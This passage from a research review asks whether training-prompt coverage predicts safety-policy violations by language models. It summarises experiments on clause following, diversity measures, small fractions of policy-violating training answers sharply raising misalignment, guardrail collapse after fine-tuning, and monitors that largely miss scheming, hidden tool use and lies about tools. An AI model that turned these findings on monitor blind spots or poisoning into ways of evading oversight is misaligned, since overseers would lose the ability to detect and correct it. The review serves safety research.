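*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* contains the most direct test of whether a model follows clauses that its fine-tuning prompts never touched. In the test, an AI dispatcher assigns trading voyages to crews under a fictional charter, which the models could not have learned in pretraining. Seven of the charter's clauses can determine which crew is chosen. Two models trained on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, while control models trained on unrelated text. All of them were then fine-tuned on thousands of examples in which the dispatcher followed the charter,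 but only five of the seven clauses ever affected the answer. Of the other two, one disqualifies a crew that has already completed three voyages that week, and the other gives priority, in certain ties, to the crew with more deferrals that quarter.

The control models learned the five practiced clauses as well as the others did, so examples were enough to teach those. On the two missing clauses, the models followed the charter at these rates:

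| Model | Unrelated documents | Documents about the charter |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 37% |

Documents about the two clauses helped both models follow them, but both still often failed to. Some of the documents also contained worked examples. When Baines and colleagues replaced those examples with descriptions of the same length, both models improved less.

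In a second experiment, the models read about an invented programming language, Python 4, then practiced four of its unusual rules but not four others. During fine-tuning, use of the practiced rules rose, and use of the other four fell in models of all three sizes. But in a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, use of the unpracticed rules rose before leveling off at about 20%, while use of the practiced ones passed 70%.

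These experiments are a hard test of teaching through reasons because the missing rules are arbitrary. The rule that a dispatcher compares deferrals before registry ranks doesn't follow from any principle of fairness, so the model has to remember it. A model might more easily infer a privacy clause from an explanation of why privacy matters. Safety policies contain both kinds of clause. A numerical threshold or a required phone number probably needs its own training prompts or has to be in the model's context when it answers. Bell and colleagues train models to use rules given in context by pairing each training prompt with a randomly chosen set of principles, so that the model practices reasoning about whatever principles it receives.

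How well a model knows a policy is also a poor predictor of whether it will follow it. Baines and colleagues trained one model on examples in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew gave the same answer. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 2% of the examples with ones that favored the cheapest crew cut this to 13%. In ordinary conversation, though, the two versions recalled and endorsed the charter about equally often, so a developer who only asked about the rules would have missed the change.

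Documents may also have little lasting effect if later training doesn't reinforce them. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares a model similar to o4-mini trained on about 340 million tokens of documents about fictional AIs that behaved well with another trained on documents about AIs that behaved badly. After reasoning training with no safety component, the two models differed on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, but not consistently on more realistic tests of chat and agents. By contrast, Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning, although their reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness. The documents also differed, since OpenAI's used fictional scenarios and did not teach the contents of a specification.

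### Identical prompts, different violation rates

Wang and colleagues use a classic result from machine learning that helps explain why prompts alone can't determine the violation rate. In informal terms,

test error ≤ training error + distance between training and test prompts + λ

Here λ is an error that training cannot remove. Prompt coverage is mainly an attempt to reduce the distance term. But that distance is between the model's representations of the prompts, which depend on how the model was trained. In the experiment, disguised attacks were far from plain harmful requests in the refusal-trained model's representations and closer in those of the model trained to reason, although both models had trained on the same harmful requests. The formula also gives only an upper limit on the violation rate, so a developer who knew every term still couldn't calculate the rate itself.

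Responses, rewards and earlier training can all change the outcome while the prompts stay the same. Jagadeesh and colleagues changed the reward, for instance, and most of the improvement disappeared. Baines and colleagues varied two other factors in their reproduction of the email agent experiment. They kept the same fine-tuning prompts but replaced some of the answers with ones that violated the specification, and they trained Qwen2.5-32B with and without the documents:

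| Documents about the specification | Answers that violate it | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0% | 6% |
| Yes | 2% | 31% |
| Yes | 20% | 67% |
| No | 0% | 44% |
| No | 2% | 65% |

The researchers wrote the bad answers to oppose the specification, so ordinary mistakes by a teacher model would probably do less damage. Still, 2% of the roughly 10,000 answers is only about 200, and judge models filtering training data can miss many errors. All five versions had the same fine-tuning prompts, so any coverage measure based on those prompts would score them equally, even though their misalignment rates ranged from 6% to 67%.

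## Does any coverage measure predict violations outside the training distribution?

No published study appears to have run the experiment needed to show that a coverage measure predicts violations of a written safety policy outside the training distribution. Researchers would have to build many training sets for the same policy, score each one for coverage, and train a model on each. They would then test the models on prompts that differ from the training data in a specified way, and check whether models trained on higher-scoring sets violated the policy less often.

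The closest studies compare dozens or hundreds of training sets, but they score the sets for variety instead of policy coverage, and they test the models' chat or reasoning skills. Experiments that measure safety usually compare only a few training sets.

### NovelSum and chat performance

Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, built 53 training sets of 10,000 conversations each. They used several selection methods, such as choosing conversations that were as far apart as possible, taking equal numbers from each cluster, or including duplicates. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each set, and GPT-4 scored the resulting models on two chat benchmarks. They then calculated how closely 11 existing measures of variety tracked the benchmark scores.

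They designed a new measure, NovelSum, to correct the mistakes they saw in the other 11. It gives each example a novelty score and adds up the scores:

novelty(x_i) = sum over j of (1 / rank of x_j) × σ(x_j)^0.5 × d(x_i, x_j)

Here d is the cosine distance between two examples, and the rank is 1 for the nearest neighbor of x_i, 2 for the next nearest, and so on. Nearby examples therefore count most. The factor σ is larger where the original pool of conversations is crowded, because texts about subjects such as math and code can have similar embeddings but teach a model different things.

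Suppose σ is 1 everywhere and an example has two neighbors, at distances of 0.1 and 0.6. Its novelty is 0.1/1 + 0.6/2, or 0.40. If the developer adds an exact copy, the example's novelty falls to 0/1 + 0.1/2 + 0.6/3, or 0.25.

These are the correlations with chat performance for NovelSum and four of the older measures. Each figure is the average of a Pearson correlation, which measures how close the points are to a straight line, and a Spearman correlation, which compares rankings.

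| Measure | What raises the score | Llama 3 8B, 53 sets | Qwen2.5 7B, 25 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelSum | Examples that differ from their neighbors, especially in crowded areas | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Partition entropy | An even spread over clusters | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Vendi score | Many independent directions in embedding space | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Facility location | A selected example close to every text in the pool | 0.77 | 0.08 |
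| Type-token ratio | A varied vocabulary | −0.27 | −0.30 |

Facility location, which is closely related to nearest-neighbor coverage, was almost useless on Qwen. Its average scores for ten kinds of training set all fell between 3.42 and 3.54, and the kind that produced the best models had the lowest score.

NovelSum's correlation of 0.97 on Llama is probably too optimistic, because Yang and colleagues designed the measure after studying where the others did poorly on the Llama training sets. The 0.90 on Qwen is a fairer test. The result is also sensitive to the formula, since raising the exponent on σ from 0.5 to 1 lowers the Llama correlation to 0.76.

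A high correlation is also easier to get when the training sets differ greatly. Some sets had only 100 unique conversations, and the Llama models trained on those did far worse than the rest. Five of the selection methods drew from the same pool without adding duplicates. Across the averages for those five, NovelSum's Pearson correlation with performance is about 0.8 on both models, although five points are too few for a precise estimate. None of these tests involved a safety policy, and the benchmarks were general chat much like the training data.

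### G-Vendi and unfamiliar problems

A measure called G-Vendi has better evidence on unfamiliar prompts. Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, calculate it by applying the Vendi score to gradients instead of embeddings. A gradient is a list of numbers that describes how training on one example would change each of a model's weights. The reason for using gradients is an approximation for how much training on example z helps with a test example z′:

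reduction in error on z′ ≈ (gradient for z) · (gradient for z′)

If the training gradients point in many directions, at least some of them are likely to help with an unfamiliar test example. The calculation has three steps:

1. A small model with 0.5 billion parameters computes a gradient for each training example, using both the prompt and the response.
2. A random projection compresses each gradient to 1,024 numbers.
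3. The Vendi formula turns the similarities between gradients into an effective number of directions.

For the experiment, a single language model wrote 1.5 million examples for each of two tasks, math problems and judging whether one statement follows from another. Jung and colleagues drew about 300 training sets from these pools at a few fixed sizes, so differences in size and answer quality could not explain much of the result. They trained a model on each set and tested it on seven unfamiliar benchmarks per task. These are the Spearman correlations between each measure and average performance:

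| Measure | Math | Statement pairs |
|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Variety of reasoning skills, labeled by language models | 0.81 | Not tested |
| Vendi score on embeddings | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Average distance between embeddings | 0.75 | 0.81 |

On tests that resembled the training data, performance was less closely linked to G-Vendi and depended more on the size of the training set. On unfamiliar benchmarks, training on 10,000 varied examples often gave better results than training on 100,000 less varied ones. This is encouraging for attempts to measure coverage, because variety mattered most on unfamiliar prompts, where developers most need a prediction.

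Embedding scores could also rank prompt sets in the wrong order. The researchers generated one set of math problems from many seed problems and only 100 personas, or fictional authors, and another from 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas. In samples of 10,000 problems, the set with more personas had the higher embedding Vendi score, 24.5 against 22.0, but the model trained on it scored 38.2 on the unfamiliar benchmarks, against 54.8 for the model trained on the other set. G-Vendi ranked the two sets correctly. A safety developer could be misled in the same way after rewriting 30 questions about home addresses in the voices of 1,000 fictional users.

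Because gradients depend on responses, G-Vendi might separate prompts that embeddings confuse. A refusal to give a home address and a helpful answer about an office address would probably produce quite different gradients, even though the questions differ by one word. But the score doesn't measure whether the responses follow the policy. A teacher model that refused and complied at random might produce more varied gradients than one that applied each clause consistently.

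The results also may not carry over to safety because math errors and safety violations tend to have different causes. When a small model gets a math problem wrong, it usually lacks the ability to solve it. A model that reveals a home address could have refused, so its violation depends more on which behavior training has encouraged.

### Weaker results for prompts alone

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*, found a much weaker link between prompt variety and performance. They collected 117,000 instructions and had one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Nemotron, write all the responses so that quality would vary less. They built training sets of 10,000 to 30,000 examples from this data, varying the number of topics, descriptive tags or distinct tokens in either the instructions or the responses. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on most of the sets and tested it on two chat benchmarks.

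Across the sets of 10,000, the measure of instruction variety that correlated best with performance was Self-BLEU (0.42), which measures how much the wording of each text overlaps with the others. The average length of the responses (0.73) and the entropy of their tokens (0.58) correlated more strongly. Length does not seem to be the whole explanation, because greater token variety still went with better performance when responses were restricted to about 500 tokens.

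The size of the effect also differed. With 10,000 examples, going from the fewest topics to the most in the instructions raised the benchmark score by about 2.4 points. Going from the least to the most token variety in the responses raised it by about 5.4 points, and by 10.1 with 30,000 examples. But more token variety in the instructions lowered the score by about 5.5 points with 10,000 examples, so variety in prompts doesn't always help.

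The judge in this study was the same model that wrote the training responses, so it might have favored models that imitated its style. The researchers report that its verdicts were the opposite of GPT-4 Turbo's in only 8% of cases, and that other judges gave similar results.

Both studies could be right despite the gap between 0.42 and NovelSum's 0.97. Li and colleagues did not test NovelSum, and they used different models and a narrower range of response quality. A correlation also depends on how much the training sets differ. A measure may easily distinguish 10,000 different conversations from 100 conversations repeated many times, but fail to rank ten reasonable training sets. Most developers who use a coverage score will be comparing reasonable sets.

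### Results from safety training

Experiments that measure safety directly show some benefit from breadth. Pham and colleagues, whose work on category balance is discussed earlier, also tested their models on attacks from SALAD-Bench, a separate safety benchmark. With 150 safety examples, 27.4% of attacks succeeded when the examples were chosen at random and 23.4% when they were spread evenly over categories. This 4-point difference is only about as large as the noise, since the reported margin for random selection was ±3.7 points. The comparison also covers only two selection methods, too few to show how well a coverage score would rank many training sets.

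Safety may not decline gradually as coverage falls. *HyperSafe* (2026) describes a system that restores safety to models after fine-tuning. Its developers removed subject domains from the system's training data one at a time. Performance held up with up to four domains missing, then fell sharply. They also removed whole categories of data, and only the loss of instruction-following data substantially raised the harmful response rate. A coverage score that weights every category equally would not capture either pattern.

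*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares models on several thousand attacks. The set of successful attacks changed more when the safety data changed than when training was repeated on the same data. Nearly all of the extra change was on attacks from one source, WildJailbreak, probably because one version of the safety data left out examples from that source. This suggests that gaps in training data can predict which familiar kinds of attack will succeed, but it doesn't show that they can predict failures on unfamiliar ones.

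### Faults found by software tests

Software testing has more direct evidence on coverage, though the outcome measured is how many faults a test suite finds. Engineers have long debated whether code coverage is useful in itself, because larger suites usually have both higher coverage and more chances to find a fault. A fair comparison therefore requires suites of the same size.

Tambon and colleagues used a regression to estimate how the chance of finding a fault changes with Prompt Coverage Adequacy, their measure of how many requirements in a program's description the tests reach. The regression accounted for the number of tests and for differences between programming tasks. In suites of three tests, raising coverage from 0% to 100% increased the estimated chance of finding a fault by 7 to 39 percentage points, depending on the benchmark and the model that measured coverage. The benefit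 shrank as the suites grew, because large suites already found most of the faults.

In a second experiment, the researchers collected faulty programs that an initial group of tests had missed, and had GPT-4.1-nano write more tests. It received either the program with its untested lines marked or the description with its untested requirements marked:

| Benchmark | Faulty programs | Found with marked code | Found with marked requirements |
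|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 88 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 68 | 23.5% | 57.4% |

Coverage may not account for all of this gap, since the model also wrote the two groups of tests from different texts. When it saw the faulty code, its tests made 61.4% of the faulty HumanEval+ programs behave differently from correct ones, but they caught only 18.2%. In many cases the model may have copied the wrong behavior from the code into the test's expected output. A third group of tests, written from the description with no requirements marked, would show how much the coverage information helped.

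For a safety policy, these results are better evidence for coverage of test prompts than for coverage of training prompts, because a training prompt has to change the model's behavior, while a software test only has to reveal a fault. The invented trading charter in the previous section showed that models can learn the clauses they are trained on and still break the others.

### Different tests measure different failures

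A coverage score might predict one kind of violation but not another. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations for problems such as deception, cheating on coding tasks and breaking the Model Spec. The average Spearman correlation across all pairs of evaluations was only 0.107.

The evaluations still had something in common. When the researchers shuffled the scores at random, 95% of the averages fell between −0.019 and 0.029. The strongest shared pattern accounted for 28.2% of the variation in the real scores, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% in the shuffled data. A combined score for the beneficial traits the researchers trained also correlated at 0.84 with a deception benchmark and 0.76 with the Model Spec evaluation.

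With only 13 models, the correlation between any two evaluations is imprecise. The models also came from one company and differed in many ways besides their safety data, so the correlations don't show how violation rates would correlate if only the prompts changed. But they are a good reason not to treat a low violation rate on jailbreaks as a sign that a model will follow the policy when acting as an agent.

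Effects may also be smaller on prompts from real use than on benchmarks. In the same researchers' main training experiment, the average gain was 9.1 points, but it was 3.6 points on the 16 evaluations that used data from real use. Those evaluations also covered different subjects, so the source of the prompts may not explain the whole difference.

### When similar data makes safety training less durable

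Developers often fine-tune a model again after its safety training, which may undo the effect of a prompt set that worked well at first. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested whether this depends on how similar the safety data is to the later training data. They selected safety examples that were similar to the later data, dissimilar to it, or random. They trained Llama 2 7B on each selection together with ordinary conversations, then fine-tuned it again on another task.

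These are the harmfulness scores with 5,000 safety examples, where lower is safer. SafeInstr is a defense that mixes some safety examples into the later training.

| Later training | Similar safety data | Random | Dissimilar safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary instructions (Alpaca) | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Ordinary instructions, with SafeInstr | 27.7% | 23.0% | 17.3% |
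| Summaries of chats (SAMSum) | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| 100 harmful examples | 67.0% | 66.7% | 69.7% |

Before the later training, the three models were almost equally safe. Afterwards, the model with similar safety data was usually the least safe, by as much as 10.3 points. But dissimilar data gave the worst result after training on 100 harmful examples, and with only 1,000 safety examples, random selection was worst after the Alpaca training.

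If a developer used the later training data as the reference set, nearest-neighbor coverage would give the similar safety examples the highest score, yet they generally gave the least durable protection. The study measured what happened after more fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that similarity is harmful in a model released without further training. A coverage score measured before the later training would also have been a poor guide to the final violation rate, because even the most durable selection left the Alpaca-trained model with a harmfulness score nearly six times as high as before that training.

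### Distance from training as a warning sign

Distance from the training data can also be useful for single conversations. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, studied monitors that read a model's conversations and flag unsafe behavior. They trained a guard model on ordinary safety data and tested it on seven kinds of failure that the data did not contain. They then combined the guard model's score with the scores of out-of-distribution detectors:

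combined score = guard score + λ × detector score

One detector used perplexity, which is high when a language model trained on safe conversations assigns the text low probability. Another used Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a conversation's internal representation is from the average for safe training conversations, scaled by how much those representations vary in each direction. The researchers chose λ without using any of the unfamiliar failures, and set the threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations would trigger an alarm.

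| Unsafe conversations | Caught by guard model | Caught with both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery and agreement | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Lying about a failed or missing tool | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

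The published average, which includes the familiar conversations, rises from 38.8% to 45.7%. On the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, the average rises from 31.3% to 39.2%. The detectors helped with jailbreaks and scheming but barely helped with the three kinds of failure the guard model missed most often.

Unfamiliar conversations can also be harmless. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model flagged none of them, while the version with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut that rate to 7.6%, and the detector still caught as many unsafe conversations. Before that, a coverage report would have shown the Swahili prompts as a large gap, even though the guard model already handled them correctly.

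The researchers also tested whether broader training data helped the guard model with new kinds of failure. Training on one additional kind sometimes helped with another, but some of the kinds were similar to begin with. To allow for this, they compared two approaches for each held-out kind:

- Six guard models each trained on one of the other six kinds. A conversation counted as caught if any of the six flagged it.
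- One guard model trained on all six kinds together.

If similarity between kinds were the only reason for the improvement, the single model should do no better than the group of six. It did much better on hidden tool use and scheming, but about the same on most other kinds. The researchers conclude that developers should not rely on diverse data alone. This is one of the more direct tests of breadth on unfamiliar failures, but like the earlier test with missing risk topics, it tested guard models, not models that follow a policy themselves.

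### What else could explain a correlation

If a study found that training sets with high coverage led to fewer violations, several other differences between the sets could be responsible:

| Other difference | How it could mislead | How to control it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the set | Larger sets tend to reach more clauses and also give the model more practice | Use the same number of prompts and similar numbers of tokens |
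| Response quality | Teams that write broad prompt sets may also check the answers more carefully | Use the same teacher, instructions and filter for every set |
| Share of harmless requests | A set with more harmful requests may teach the model to refuse more often | Fix the share, and report both kinds of violation |
| Starting model | Earlier training may already have taught some clauses | Start every run from the same model, then repeat with another |
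| Judge | A judge may prefer one style of refusal or misread a clause | Use at least two judges and check a sample by hand |

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's internal activations on test prompts before fine-tuning partly predict how well aligned its answers to those prompts will be afterwards. Some failures may therefore be predictable without any information about the fine-tuning data, and a coverage score is useful only if it improves on such a prediction. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) points out that generalization has repeatedly surprised researchers, and that current predictions rely on heuristics from earlier experiments.

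A correlation may also disappear once developers start writing prompts to raise the score. In the example policy, adding one prompt for each of the four empty privacy clauses would raise clause coverage from 80% to 100%, but four prompts out of 1,004 would probably have little effect on the model.

Yang and colleagues found a similar problem with diversity scores. Each existing measure favored training sets selected by its own criterion. In the Llama experiment, selecting only conversations at least a minimum distance apart gave a Vendi score 31% higher than selecting by clusters, but the resulting models performed worse.

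Aiming for a high score sometimes works. When Yang and colleagues selected conversations to raise NovelSum, the resulting model beat those from all the other selection methods they compared. Jung and colleagues repeatedly generated new examples and kept only those in sparsely filled areas of gradient space, which improved performance on unfamiliar benchmarks. In both cases the researchers trained new models to see whether the higher score had helped, and a safety developer would need to do the same.

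### An experiment that could answer the question

The missing experiment is feasible with small models, since Jung and colleagues fine-tuned more than 300 of them. Using the example policy of 20 clauses, researchers would first choose four clauses, one from each section, to leave out of every training set. They would then write a large pool of prompts for the other 16 and have one teacher answer all of them under the full policy.

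The researchers build 36 training sets of 1,000 prompts each from this pool. A set covers 4, 10 or all 16 clauses, and its prompts are either all ordinary chats or a mixture of chats and agent tasks. There are six sets for each of the six combinations. The covered clauses are chosen at random so that the broad sets don't happen to contain all the easy ones.

When the total number of prompts is fixed, a set that covers more clauses has fewer prompts for each. With 1,000 prompts, the average is 250 per clause for 4 clauses and about 63 for 16. If the broad sets gave worse results, having fewer prompts per clause might be the reason. The researchers could run a second version with exactly 50 prompts per covered clause and fill the rest of each set with everyday conversations unrelated to the policy. The total amount of safety training would then rise with coverage. Neither version isolates breadth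 completely, but a measure that predicts violations in both would be much more convincing.

The researchers then test every model on several kinds of probe:

| Unfamiliar respect | Example |
|---|---|
| None | A short English question about a clause in the training set |
| Clause | A question under one of the four clauses set aside |
| Setting | A task with a tool that appears in none of the training sets |
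| Language | A question in Portuguese, if all the training prompts are in English |
| Format | A role-play, if none of the training prompts uses one |

Each kind needs both requests that the policy forbids and requests that it permits. The same four clauses need to be set aside for every model. Otherwise, models trained on broad sets would be tested on fewer unfamiliar clauses than the others and would look better for that reason alone.

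The number of training sets matters more than the number of prompts in each, because each trained model provides only one point for the correlation. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of size r at the usual 5% significance level, the number of sets is approximately

n = (2.80 / arctanh(r))² + 3

This gives about 29 sets for a correlation of 0.5 and 85 for a correlation of 0.3. The estimate would still be rough. With 29 sets and an observed correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.16 to 0.73.

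Measurement error in the violation rates increases the number of training sets needed. Suppose the average violation rate is 15% and the standard deviation of the true rates across models is 5 percentage points. With 100 independent probes per model, detecting a true correlation of 0.5 would take about 45 training sets. With 400 probes, it would take about 33, so 36 sets should be enough. Testing 36 models on 400 probes of each of five kinds would produce 72,000 responses for the judges to score, not counting repeat runs with other random seeds.

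The researchers should also choose one main coverage measure before seeing the results. If they tried ten measures that were unrelated to each other and to violations, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one appeared significant. A strict correction for ten measures would raise the number of training sets needed from 29 to about 47.

Looking at individual clauses can yield more information from the same models. The 36 models and 16 available clauses give 576 model-clause pairs, and the model was trained on prompts for the clause in only some of them. Comparing the same clause across models would show how much missing prompts raise its violation rate, without confusing hard clauses with those that had no prompts. The analysis would have to account for correlation between results from the same model.

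A useful measure should also work on training sets and models that played no part in developing it. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a suitable test for a related problem, predicting which kinds of misalignment will appear after a model is fine-tuned on a dataset. Its forecasters learn from 12 weaker models and predict the behavior of five stronger ones on new datasets. The test compares their predictions with simple baselines, such as how often each failure occurred in the earlier cases. A coverage measure should beat the same kind of baseline, and also a prediction based on the model's violation rates before any policy training.

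In a final round, a separate team could write new prompt sets solely to raise the score on the winning measure, using the same number of prompts and the same teacher. If those sets scored higher but the models trained on them broke the policy just as often on the unfamiliar probes, developers could still use the measure to compare existing sets, but not as a target for writing new ones.
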